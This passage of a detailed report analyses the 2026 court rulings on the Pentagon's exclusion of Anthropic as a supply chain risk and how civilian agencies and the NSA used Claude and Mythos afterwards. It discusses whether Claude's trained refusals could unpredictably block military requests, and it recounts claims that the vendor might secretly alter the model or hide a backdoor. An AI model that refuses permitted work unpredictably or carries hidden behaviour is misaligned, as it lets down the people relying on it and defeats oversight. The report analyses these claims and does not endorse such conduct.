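On April 8 the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. It acknowledged that Anthropic had raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk and what is urgent enough to justify skipping the normal procedure, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It also expected Anthropic to suffer "some degree of irreparable harm". But the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single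 private company" against judicial control over how the military gets AI during an active conflict, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. They expedited the case instead. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sat on that panel and noted no disagreement, but she later dissented from the final ruling. The April order therefore did not reliably predict how each judge would read the statute.

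### Retaliation for speech

Lin's August ruling was a summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the parties do not dispute the important facts. To win its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response.

The government argued that Anthropic had only been negotiating a contract and that this was not speech. Lin disagreed, relying on Supreme Court rulings that a negotiation can raise matters of great public concern. Anthropic had discussed when a government should use AI for surveillance and weapons, which concerns far more people than the parties to one contract. The government did not dispute that its response would deter others. Lin's evidence for the motive was the language of the two posts, their timing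 a day after Amodei's public refusal, and the complaints in the risk memorandum about Anthropic's statements to the press.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. It said it would have reached the same risk assessment if Anthropic had refused the contract term silently. It also noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty until it refused the term. Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum supports this argument, because he tied the exclusion to whether Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses" by that Friday.

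One of Lin's answers is weak. Government lawyers had told her that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and she took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have spared Anthropic from exclusion. But the Pentagon could have kept that worry and still honoured the bargain Hegseth had offered. Her other evidence is better. The same limits had applied for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for classified work. A refusal to sign a Pentagon contract also does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth told contractors to end business with Anthropic that was unrelated to the military.

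Governments have more latitude to respond to speech when they act as employers or customers. Under the *Pickering* test, named after a Supreme Court case about a teacher, a judge weighs the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that the test did not apply, because a government-wide ban combined with a boycott by private firms goes well beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would win even under *Pickering*, because the measures went much further than the asserted danger required.

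At the July 30 hearing, Lin tested the limits of the government's position by asking whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no, according to Parloff's live coverage in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to give notice and a hearing before it takes away certain legal rights. Anthropic had no right to a Pentagon contract, so Lin first had to decide whether it had lost anything the Constitution protects. She applied the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which damage to a company's reputation counts if the company also loses a legal right. In the section 3252 exclusion, the government treated Anthropic as an adversary of the United States, and the government's actions together took away the company's right to compete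 for federal work.

Lin relied heavily on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The D.C. Circuit held that before listing the company, the Pentagon had to notify it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, unless there was a specific need for urgency.

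In a reply, Anthropic could have corrected the risk memorandum's main factual mistake, the belief that the company could access installed models. Lin saw no urgency, since the Pentagon decided when to install a new version and so had time to hear from Anthropic first. Secrecy had not prevented a hearing either, since the government filed its entire record publicly. Lin accepted that many section 3252 exclusions need no prior hearing, because the target is a foreign company without constitutional rights or the danger is immediate.

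### The Administrative Procedure Act

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts strike down an agency's action if it exceeds the law, skips a required step or lacks a rational explanation. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and argued that he therefore could not have meant the post as a binding order. Lin rejected this argument because Hegseth had said the ban took effect immediately, had never withdrawn it, and could enforce it by quietly declining to renew contracts. Law firms had already told clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

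On the section 3252 exclusion itself, Lin read the statute's definition as covering "covert acts or hacks", not a supplier's open position on contract terms. The statute's history supports her reading. A 2010 Senate report warned of counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A commentary in Lawfare, a legal publication, describes the statute's list as "espionage verbs" and traces the law to malware that a foreign intelligence service spread through classified networks from a USB drive. Lin said the Pentagon's finding failed even under the greatest deference, because nothing in the record gave a concrete reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic.

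Lin also found procedural failures. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees. The wrong under secretary had also written the risk assessment. The government called these errors harmless. Lin replied that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the decision, and that Hegseth might have decided differently with better information.

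Finally, she held that the official reasons were probably a pretext. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an official to begin a review with a preferred outcome in mind. The agency in that case had spent six weeks on its review, while Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

### Claims against other agencies, and the claim Anthropic lost

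A separate provision, 5 U.S.C. § 558, forbids agencies from imposing sanctions or issuing orders without legal authority. Lin ruled against the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies on this claim because they had ordered an end to the use of Claude. She ruled for five others, including Veterans Affairs and NASA, because the record did not show that their actions were final. Those five still lost on the speech and due process claims. Anthropic conceded that four bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board, had not taken part.

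Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had no power under any statute or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. It had mentioned a few procurement statutes only in passing, and the Supreme Court has held that exceeding a statute is not in itself a constitutional violation. Lin instead found the order unlawful because it punished speech and gave Anthropic no hearing. Her ruling therefore does not prevent a president from ever ordering the whole government to drop a vendor, and an order with documented security reasons and a fair procedure could be lawful under her reasoning.

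### What the August judgment blocks

Lin struck down the section 3252 exclusion and the Hegseth directive, and permanently barred agencies from carrying out the measures. The government had asked her to send the exclusion back for correction while leaving it in force, as the D.C. Circuit had done in *Hesai*. She refused because the errors in *Hesai* were only procedural, whereas the Pentagon had also misapplied the statute. She also found no demonstrated harm from the five months under the preliminary injunction. MeriTalk notes that the Pentagon can still lawfully choose another vendor.

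It is unclear whether the government has appealed this judgment. The usual 60-day deadline would have been October 26 if the court entered judgment on the day of the ruling. The Clearinghouse's mid-November summary of the D.C. Circuit case does not mention an appeal. The government's earlier appeal probably matters little now, because it concerned only the preliminary injunction, which the permanent one has replaced.

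### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Both had signalled their view at oral argument on May 19. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They also questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth on such a matter.

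The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, and that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". Judges have good reason to defer, because they can't test a military system themselves, and wrongly keeping a dangerous supplier would put soldiers at risk. But Congress told the D.C. Circuit to review these exclusions and listed the grounds for striking them down, so the court cannot simply accept whatever the secretary concludes.

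The majority did not require hostile intent. It took "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713 to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes the opinion from Anthropic's petition. Under that definition, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The statute's reference to "any person" also supports this reading. A well-meaning supplier can disrupt a military system, and Congress may have wanted to cover that danger.

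Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority relied on how Anthropic trains Claude, since that training could constrain operations even if the company cannot access an installed model. The majority also cited Claude's past refusals and the Pentagon's need for new versions. Anthropic's lack of access to installed models, which had hurt the Pentagon's case most in California, therefore made little difference in Washington.

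The majority accepted the Pentagon's wish for a clean break as an adequate reason why less drastic measures would not suffice. That reason is sensible, but it was missing from Michael's memorandum, and courts normally judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted.

The Pentagon had not followed the notice procedure that section 4713 requires, but the majority called the error harmless because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That let the court uphold the exclusion without finding that the situation had been urgent. Hegseth's refusal on June 3 to reconsider suggests that the majority was right about this, but he had publicly called the decision final before the formal process began. If a court treats a missing hearing as harmless because the official would not have listened, the right to a hearing gives the least protection to the suppliers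 who most need it, those facing an official who has already decided.

On the speech claim, the majority concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the exclusion had no connection to its public advocacy on AI safety. The ultimatum supports the first conclusion. The second is harder to accept in full, because Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's public statements among the reasons the risk it posed had grown. The majority could still have ruled for the Pentagon by finding that the contract dispute alone would have led to the same exclusion.

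### Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have held that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk as defined in section 4713. The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, but it almost certainly omits a "not", since the majority's position was that Anthropic did. At the May argument, the judges pressed both sides about the statute, which Whitford calls relatively untested in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026). The phrase "spectacular overreach" in the headline is Henderson's description of the Pentagon's actions.

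Her side has a good argument from the text. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list, such as "otherwise manipulate", in light of the specific terms before it, and here those terms suggest tampering. If "manipulate" means merely "arrange, operate, or control", it describes what every software company does to its own product. Section 4713 also requires that the person act "so as to" surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the system's function, which suggests that the person must act for that purpose.

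The majority can reply that Congress knew how to require malice, because it put "maliciously" before one item in the list but not the others. For example, a company can "extract data" from a customer for ordinary commercial reasons, and an agency would still want to exclude its product. Neither reading is absurd. Henderson's better fits the statute's evident focus on tampering, while the majority's gives more weight to the differences between the two definitions.

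### Where the rulings differ and why

| Question | Lin on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority on section 4713 | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes, the law concerns covert acts by an adversary | No, it covers any person who could manipulate a system | The statutes |
| Did the evidence show a risk? | No concrete reason to expect sabotage | Claude's training could constrain operations | The statutes, since the majority did not look for sabotage |
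| Had the Pentagon ruled out milder measures? | No, it only asserted that it had | Yes, it had shown enough | Trust in the executive |
| Did the missing procedure matter? | Yes, a reply might have changed the decision | No, Hegseth would have decided the same | Trust in the executive |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No, it reacted to a refused contract term | Partly the record, partly trust |

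Mondaq stresses that the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reading of the definition rather than rejecting it. Both courts can be right on this point because they were interpreting different wording.

The two courts disagreed about speech partly because they reviewed different government actions. The difference in statutes doesn't explain the disagreement, since the same First Amendment applies in both courts. Both had the same basic facts, but Lin also ruled on Trump's directive and Hegseth's commercial boycott, whose wording and extraordinary breadth are the clearest signs of punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 exclusion, which covers Pentagon purchases and is easier to explain as a buyer's decision.

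The remaining difference between the rulings is how closely each court examined the government's explanation. Lin compared it with what officials did, such as continuing to negotiate with Anthropic after excluding the company, and concluded that they did not believe their own explanation. The majority asked whether Hegseth could reasonably have reached his conclusion. If Lin had heard the section 4713 case, she might well have accepted the broader definition and still ruled for Anthropic on speech and notice. Katsas and Rao would have found it much harder to defer to the government in the section 3252 case, because they would have had to explain how an American company with a security clearance was "an adversary".

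### Is a disclosed limit a supply chain risk?

Whether a usage limit can make a model fail during an operation depends on whether the limit exists only in the contract or also in the model. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans existed only in the contract, so it could not have made Claude fail in this way. At most, Anthropic could have complained or sued if it later learned of a breach. A buyer that dislikes such a term can decline it and buy elsewhere.

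Training is different, because a model may refuse a request just when someone needs the answer. Even if a vendor discloses what it trains its model to avoid, the buyer can't know exactly which requests will trigger a refusal. For example, a model might rank a list of buildings by military importance for an officer one day, then refuse when the officer rephrases the question the next. Such a refusal could disrupt an operation whatever the vendor's motives, which is the majority's best point. Declining the contract may not solve the problem, because the model can still come inside another company's product.

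Other frontier vendors also train their models to refuse some requests, so the training argument supports careful testing of every vendor's model but doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. Anthropic differed from the other vendors in refusing to sign, so the argument again depends on the contract term.

The Pentagon could answer that the refusal is evidence about future training, since a company that insists on a limit in writing may also build it into its next model. This inference is fair, and it is a good reason to test the next model for that behaviour. It is a weaker reason to exclude the company, because the Pentagon already tests each new version before using it.

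Anthropic's two prohibitions therefore look like terms that a buyer can decline. If the majority has read Section 4713 correctly, it may still cover refusals that come from training, but the secretary would then need evidence of how the model behaves. The Pentagon had some evidence, but the best-documented example came from the CDC, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov.

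### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider or, failing that, the full D.C. Circuit to hear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the petition's four arguments, which concern the definition, the missing notice, due process and retaliation. Anthropic says the majority's reading "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors", even without evidence of bad motives. It argues that a law aimed at hostile foreign actors now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports the company's warning that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

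"Unchecked" is somewhat overstated, because an agency head must still find a significant risk, conclude that exclusion is necessary and notify Congress, and a supplier can still go to court. But these checks are weaker if a court excuses a missing hearing and accepts a reason, absent from the original memorandum, for rejecting milder measures.

The due process argument may be the most promising, because Anthropic can cite the D.C. Circuit's own recent decision in *Hesai*. On August 19, the day after that decision, Anthropic sent the panel a new ruling as additional authority, almost certainly *Hesai*. The *Hesai* court would not presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference, whereas the panel in Anthropic's case found that it would have made none. The government could try to distinguish the cases by pointing to Hegseth's later refusal to reconsider.

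*Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting the petition on October 20. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and is consistent with Catholic teaching. Anthropic also had much more outside support than the Pentagon before the panel ruled. Its backers included 149 former judges, former secretaries of the military services, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations, while the docket lists one brief for the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Such briefs can show judges how wide a ruling's effects may be, but having more of them is little evidence that a party is right on the law.

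The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This is hard to reconcile with the panel's statement in April that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", though a question can be new and difficult without affecting many other cases. How many it affects depends on how often agencies use section 4713 against domestic companies, and so far Anthropic is the prominent example.

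Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. It had not announced whether it would do so by November 20, when he made the prediction. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These show that the judges are willing to reverse such rulings, but the odds also depend on how many similar petitions they rejected in those years. A majority of the active judges would have to vote for a rehearing. Even if they did, the exclusion would remain in force unless the court separately suspended it.

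### What contractors must do

Contractors on Pentagon work should assume that the section 4713 exclusion is in force. But according to Mondaq, they have no duty to remove Claude or certify that they don't use it until a contracting officer directs them to in writing. The direction may come in a letter, a contract change or a new solicitation, and a prime contractor may pass it on through a subcontract. The Pentagon has already asked some contractors for certifications. Mondaq expected more enforcement as the department approached September 30, its deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activity.

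A contractor should find out now where it uses Claude on Pentagon contracts, including in programming tools and subcontractors' products, because it may make a false statement to the government if it signs a certification without checking. Searching SAM.gov is not enough, because Steptoe found in October that the Pentagon had posted no entry for Anthropic. A cautious company may prefer to stop using Claude on Pentagon work before being told to, since government lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that section 4713 bars such use. It can still use Claude for unrelated commercial work, because the government has conceded that Hegseth had no power to ban that.

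Neither exclusion applies to civilian work, and Lin's judgment stops agencies from enforcing Trump's directive. A contractor can use Claude if its contract and the agency's security rules allow it. The agency may still prefer another model, and the contractor has to follow any restriction the agency lawfully puts in the contract.

Companies that do both military and civilian work have the hardest task. Suppose a firm sells the same scheduling software to the Army and to Veterans Affairs, and its programmers use Claude. It can keep using Claude for the Veterans Affairs version, but if an Army contracting officer tells it to remove Anthropic's products, it will have to separate the two versions or stop using Claude for both. The exclusion clearly covers the model, but it is less clear whether it covers work people have already done with it, so the firm should also ask the officer in writing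 whether the instruction applies to code that Claude helped write earlier.

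## Other agencies and Claude after the Pentagon's exclusion

The Pentagon's exclusion covered only its own purchases, but President Trump had already told every other agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Civilian agencies began complying the same day. By April 2026 the California injunction had allowed them to use Claude again, and several wanted Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was good at finding flaws in software. The press reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using the model.

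### Civilian agencies drop Claude

In his February 27 post, Trump directed "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help them. He cited no statute and left it unclear whether a civilian agency in the middle of a Claude project had six months or had to stop immediately.

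Several agencies had projects that used Claude. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) lists the Department of Health and Human Services, where staff could ask Claude questions, and the Office of Personnel Management, which had a pilot. Claude was also available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had recently used it to help plan a rover's drive on Mars.

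The General Services Administration (GSA) removed Anthropic from its shared AI platform, USAi, and from the Multiple Award Schedule on the day of the post. It also ended the company's OneGov deal. In GSA's statement, Administrator Edward Forst spoke of "rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security" and did not allege any flaw in Claude. Agencies could in principle still have bought Claude through other contracts, but the schedule is the government's main purchasing channel, with over $52.5 billion in sales in the 2025 fiscal year.

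The August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what other agencies did:

| Agency | Action |
|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude on February 27 |
| State Department | Told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and remove it as a subcontractor |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused on February 28 to authorise a Claude model |
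| Treasury | Announced on March 2 that it was ending all use, and had removed the models by the end of the week |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Sent Anthropic stop-work orders and paused funded work that used its models |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access on March 3 "until further guidance is received" |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks for all its staff |

Any agency can take these steps without an exclusion order, as many had done with DeepSeek a year earlier. This time the agencies all acted at once, on one person's instruction. In its message, the State Department gave its reason as "[p]er POTUS". The result was close to a government-wide exclusion, but without a council recommendation, notice to the supplier or signed orders. There was also no exceptions procedure that a laboratory could use to finish an experiment with Claude.

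Cancelling Anthropic's own contracts would have achieved little. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) found only one contract with the company, an $18,960 State Department award, on USAspending.gov, the public database of federal spending. Most agencies probably got Claude through resellers, cloud providers and other contractors, or got it at the nominal OneGov price. This explains why officials turned to firewalls and told staff to look for Anthropic among their subcontractors.

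### After the injunction

Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's directive on March 26. On April 3, GSA withdrew its February announcement and returned Anthropic to the schedule. It also said it would offer Claude in its GSA Chat tool and keep allowing other systems to connect to Anthropic's products.

The injunction didn't require anyone to buy Claude, so an agency that had switched to another model could keep using that model. Since Lin's permanent ruling in August, no part of the February 27 order has been binding on civilian agencies.

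### Mythos and the NSA

On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, through which it offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. The model can find software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. A bank or power company can use it to repair its systems before someone attacks them, but a hostile government could use it to break in. Anthropic therefore limited access to about 40 organisations, according to Axios, or about 50, according to the Congressional Research Service. It publicly named only 12.

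On April 19, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the NSA was among the unnamed users. Two anonymous sources said the agency was using the model, but only one said that other parts of the Pentagon were too, so that claim is weaker. Axios did not know how the NSA was using Mythos, but noted that other organisations mostly used it to search their own systems for flaws. The Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story.

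In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, which means breaking into other countries' networks. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use, but it was unclear whether they took part in operations. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays the same Financial Times report, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other.

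The NSA may have been interested in Mythos because it also runs on older chips, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Intelligence agencies reportedly lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on their classified networks. If so, the NSA had few alternatives, even though the Pentagon had agreements with eight other technology companies for AI on its classified systems by May 1. The Times also reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had personally approved the arrangement.

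Officials have confirmed much less on the record. Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC on May 1 that the NSA and the Commerce Department were evaluating all frontier models, including Chinese ones, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. His statement covers testing Mythos but not using it in operations. He called Mythos a separate "national security moment" and said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO Says Anthropic Won’t Be DOD Vendor* reports that he told a Politico conference the company would not be a Pentagon vendor.

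Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on June 11 that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had told him that Mythos got into almost all the classified systems it was tested against within hours. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no agency has publicly confirmed this. Warner is a well-placed source, but his account is secondhand. How alarming the result is also depends on how many systems the testers chose and whether the model started from inside the network. If accurate, Warner's account shows that officials tested Mythos on some of the government's most sensitive systems.

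In November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and not for anything Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He did not say that the department had stopped using Claude, and his answer does not rule out the kind of work the NSA reportedly does with Mythos.

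### The White House and the other departments

Agencies that wanted Mythos asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) whether they could use it. On April 14, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed officials at Cabinet departments. According to Bloomberg's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, carried in the Miami Herald, OMB was setting up protections that would let agencies begin using the model. Gizmodo's *White House Is Reportedly Ready to Drop Its Anthropic Beef* lists the recipients as the departments of Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice, State and, despite the exclusion, Defense.

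OMB quickly played this down. A spokesperson said it was "not giving access to anything to agencies" and had no policy process under way, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). Barbaccia's email shows that OMB was preparing for access but had not yet decided to give it. He wrote that OMB was working with model providers and the intelligence community on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He expected to know more within weeks but made no commitments.

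On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House. Less than seven weeks earlier, Bessent had announced that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products. The meeting covered the government's use of Mythos and Anthropic's security practices, and both sides called it productive. Axios's sources expected the next steps to involve departments other than the Pentagon.

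The Treasury and the Department of Energy had reason to want Mythos because they help protect the financial system and the electric grid, which both run on software that a model like Mythos could attack. With access, they could see where companies and local governments were vulnerable and help them prepare. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), an unnamed administration official said that "[e]very agency except War wants to" use Anthropic, and that all the intelligence agencies already did. The official was probably exaggerating. A second official accused the company of using "fear tactics" and said it was using Mythos to "find friendly ears in the government", but accepted that the government had to evaluate every model.

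The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian networks, so it would seem to need a tool for finding flaws more than most agencies do. Its parent department blocked Anthropic's tools in March and received OMB's email in April, but neither fact shows whether CISA itself obtained Mythos.

At a Senate hearing where Rudd testified, Senator Elissa Slotkin urged the Pentagon to use Mythos as well, to search its own systems for gaps, according to Defense Daily's *Slotkin*.

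### How the NSA's use could be lawful

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it has to follow both Hegseth's section 4713 exclusion, which governs purchases, and the chief information officer's memorandum, which orders removal. It could comply with one while violating the other.

An exemption would be the simplest explanation. The Decoder's article on offensive operations says that supplies to the NSA were exempt from the ban, and Wiles's reported approval would be consistent with that. The department could waive its own memorandum fairly easily. But a new purchase would also require Hegseth to narrow the section 4713 decision he signed, because the statute does not give that power to Wiles, the White House chief of staff. No public document shows that Hegseth narrowed it. Lin's account of the memorandum describes an instruction to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks"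 and mentions no exemption for the NSA.

The documents better support the transition period as an explanation for continued use, though mainly for older models. Pentagon offices had until early September to remove Anthropic's products. CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed, which was within this period. The transition is a weaker explanation for the adoption of Mythos, which Anthropic announced a month after the removal order. It also cannot justify use that continued into the autumn, unless someone extended the deadline.

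Testing is the best-supported explanation for the NSA's early access. Michael said publicly that the agency was evaluating every frontier model, and it would be reckless to leave out one that might break into classified networks. The government can test a product without intending to buy it, as it did with DeepSeek's models. Free access to a model is arguably not a procurement, in which case section 4713 would not apply. Anthropic told Lin that it had committed resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers", but this does not establish the terms on which the NSA got Mythos. Testing would still have required separate equipment or a waiver if the model ran on Pentagon networks. Testing also cannot explain the offensive operations that the Financial Times reported.

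The NSA could also have reached Mythos through another agency, though there is no evidence that it did. The Pentagon's exclusion does not bind the Department of Energy or the CIA, and either could lawfully use the model and pass the flaws it found to the NSA. British intelligence has a comparable arrangement, with access through the UK's AI Security Institute. However, one of Axios's sources said the NSA itself had access, and it would have little need for Anthropic's engineers on site if another agency were running the model. Buying through an intermediary would not necessarily avoid the exclusion, since the agency that pays normally remains responsible for the risk.

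The documents therefore support temporary continued use of Claude models already in service, and Michael's statement supports testing. Operational use of Mythos would most likely require an exemption to be lawful, and the only evidence of one comes from press reports.

### Export controls and the return of Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two more models. It offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers "in collaboration with" the government. It released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to the Congressional Research Service.

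Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers, probably because it could not quickly determine every user's nationality. It restored them after Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce's order therefore caused the 18-day suspension of Fable 5, although the order covered only foreign nationals and Anthropic chose to shut out everyone else. American agencies that used the models through Anthropic's own service presumably lost them too. A copy installed on a classified network should have kept working, because Anthropic cannot access models once the government has installed them.

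Some analysts thought Commerce wanted to keep the Chinese government from gaining access to Mythos. Others complained that outsiders could not see how the department had decided to impose the controls or why it reversed them. Export controls are based on what foreigners could do with a product, and the Pentagon's exclusion was not, so the government can consistently impose both on one company. Together they put Anthropic in the unusual position of being unable to sell to the Pentagon and, for 18 days, unable to sell its best models to foreigners.

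In an interview that Axios (2026) published on June 19, Trump said that the previous week he had come to see Anthropic as a national security threat, though he indicated that relations had since improved. Taken literally, this dates his concern to more than three months after he ordered every agency to drop the company. He may have been speaking loosely, since his February post had already accused Anthropic of jeopardizing national security.

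Relations with the civilian government continued to improve. Trump had Amodei to dinner in September, and on October 27 GSA and Anthropic announced a new agreement, described in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The agreement gives agencies 40% off Claude, charged by the token with no minimum spending, and replaces the $1 offer, which was due to expire on October 31. It covers all three branches of the federal government as well as state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

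Anthropic says about 500 government organisations in the United States now use Claude and that weekly users of its government version have increased about eightfold since February. Nobody has independently verified these figures, and February may be an unusually low starting point if the ban had already reduced use. Still, civilian agencies did not treat the Pentagon's finding as a warning about the product. The new agreement does not lift the exclusion. Michael repeated in September that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He said so again in November.

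### Incoherence or different risks

Critics of the exclusion can argue that the government's conduct shows it never believed its own case. Michael wrote in the March memorandum that Anthropic was a hostile party that might hide a backdoor in its model. If officials believed that, they would not let the company's engineers work inside the NSA or help adapt a model for use against China and Iran. A saboteur could do more damage at the NSA than almost anywhere else in government. Lin drew a similar conclusion from the talks about Mythos and noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain them.

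The Pentagon's defenders can reply that the same supplier poses different risks in different jobs. The operational uncertainty Thayer objects to arises when a military mission depends on the tool. An analyst searching for a software flaw can check whether the flaw is real and try another tool if Claude refuses to help, but an officer directing an attack may not have time to do either. Anthropic's limits also matter less for breaking into foreign networks, because its usage policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations. An energy official worried about the grid has little reason to care about Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons.

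This reply is convincing for the civilian agencies, which face different risks from the Pentagon's and can lawfully reach their own decisions. It is less convincing for the NSA. Anthropic's other limit concerns mass surveillance of Americans, which matters more to an agency that intercepts communications than to most military units. The public does not know whether Anthropic kept that limit when it supplied Mythos, or whether the NSA accepted it.

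The reply also creates a problem for the Pentagon. If the danger depends on the use, Hegseth could have excluded Anthropic from weapons and battlefield command systems and left the rest of the department free to buy from it. Instead, he excluded all its products because he found that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. An exemption for the NSA would suggest that a narrower exclusion was reasonably available.

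Michael's explanation in November fits the argument about different uses much better than his original memorandum does. He told CNBC that Anthropic was a risk because its terms stopped the Pentagon and its suppliers from using Claude for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. These restrictions are broader than the two that Anthropic had insisted on keeping in the winter negotiations, and he did not explain the difference. He also no longer mentioned hidden backdoors. The NSA's reported use of Mythos badly undermines the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its models, but it weakens the complaint about terms much less, since a department can reasonably refuse a supplier's conditions for one job and accept them for another.

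## Testing models before release and sharing the results

An agency considering a model such as Mythos can rarely test it alone, but two federal arrangements assess what such models can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with developers that go back to 2024. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on June 2, 2026, added a classified process in which the National Security Agency (NSA) judges how good a model is at hacking.

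### CAISI's agreements with developers

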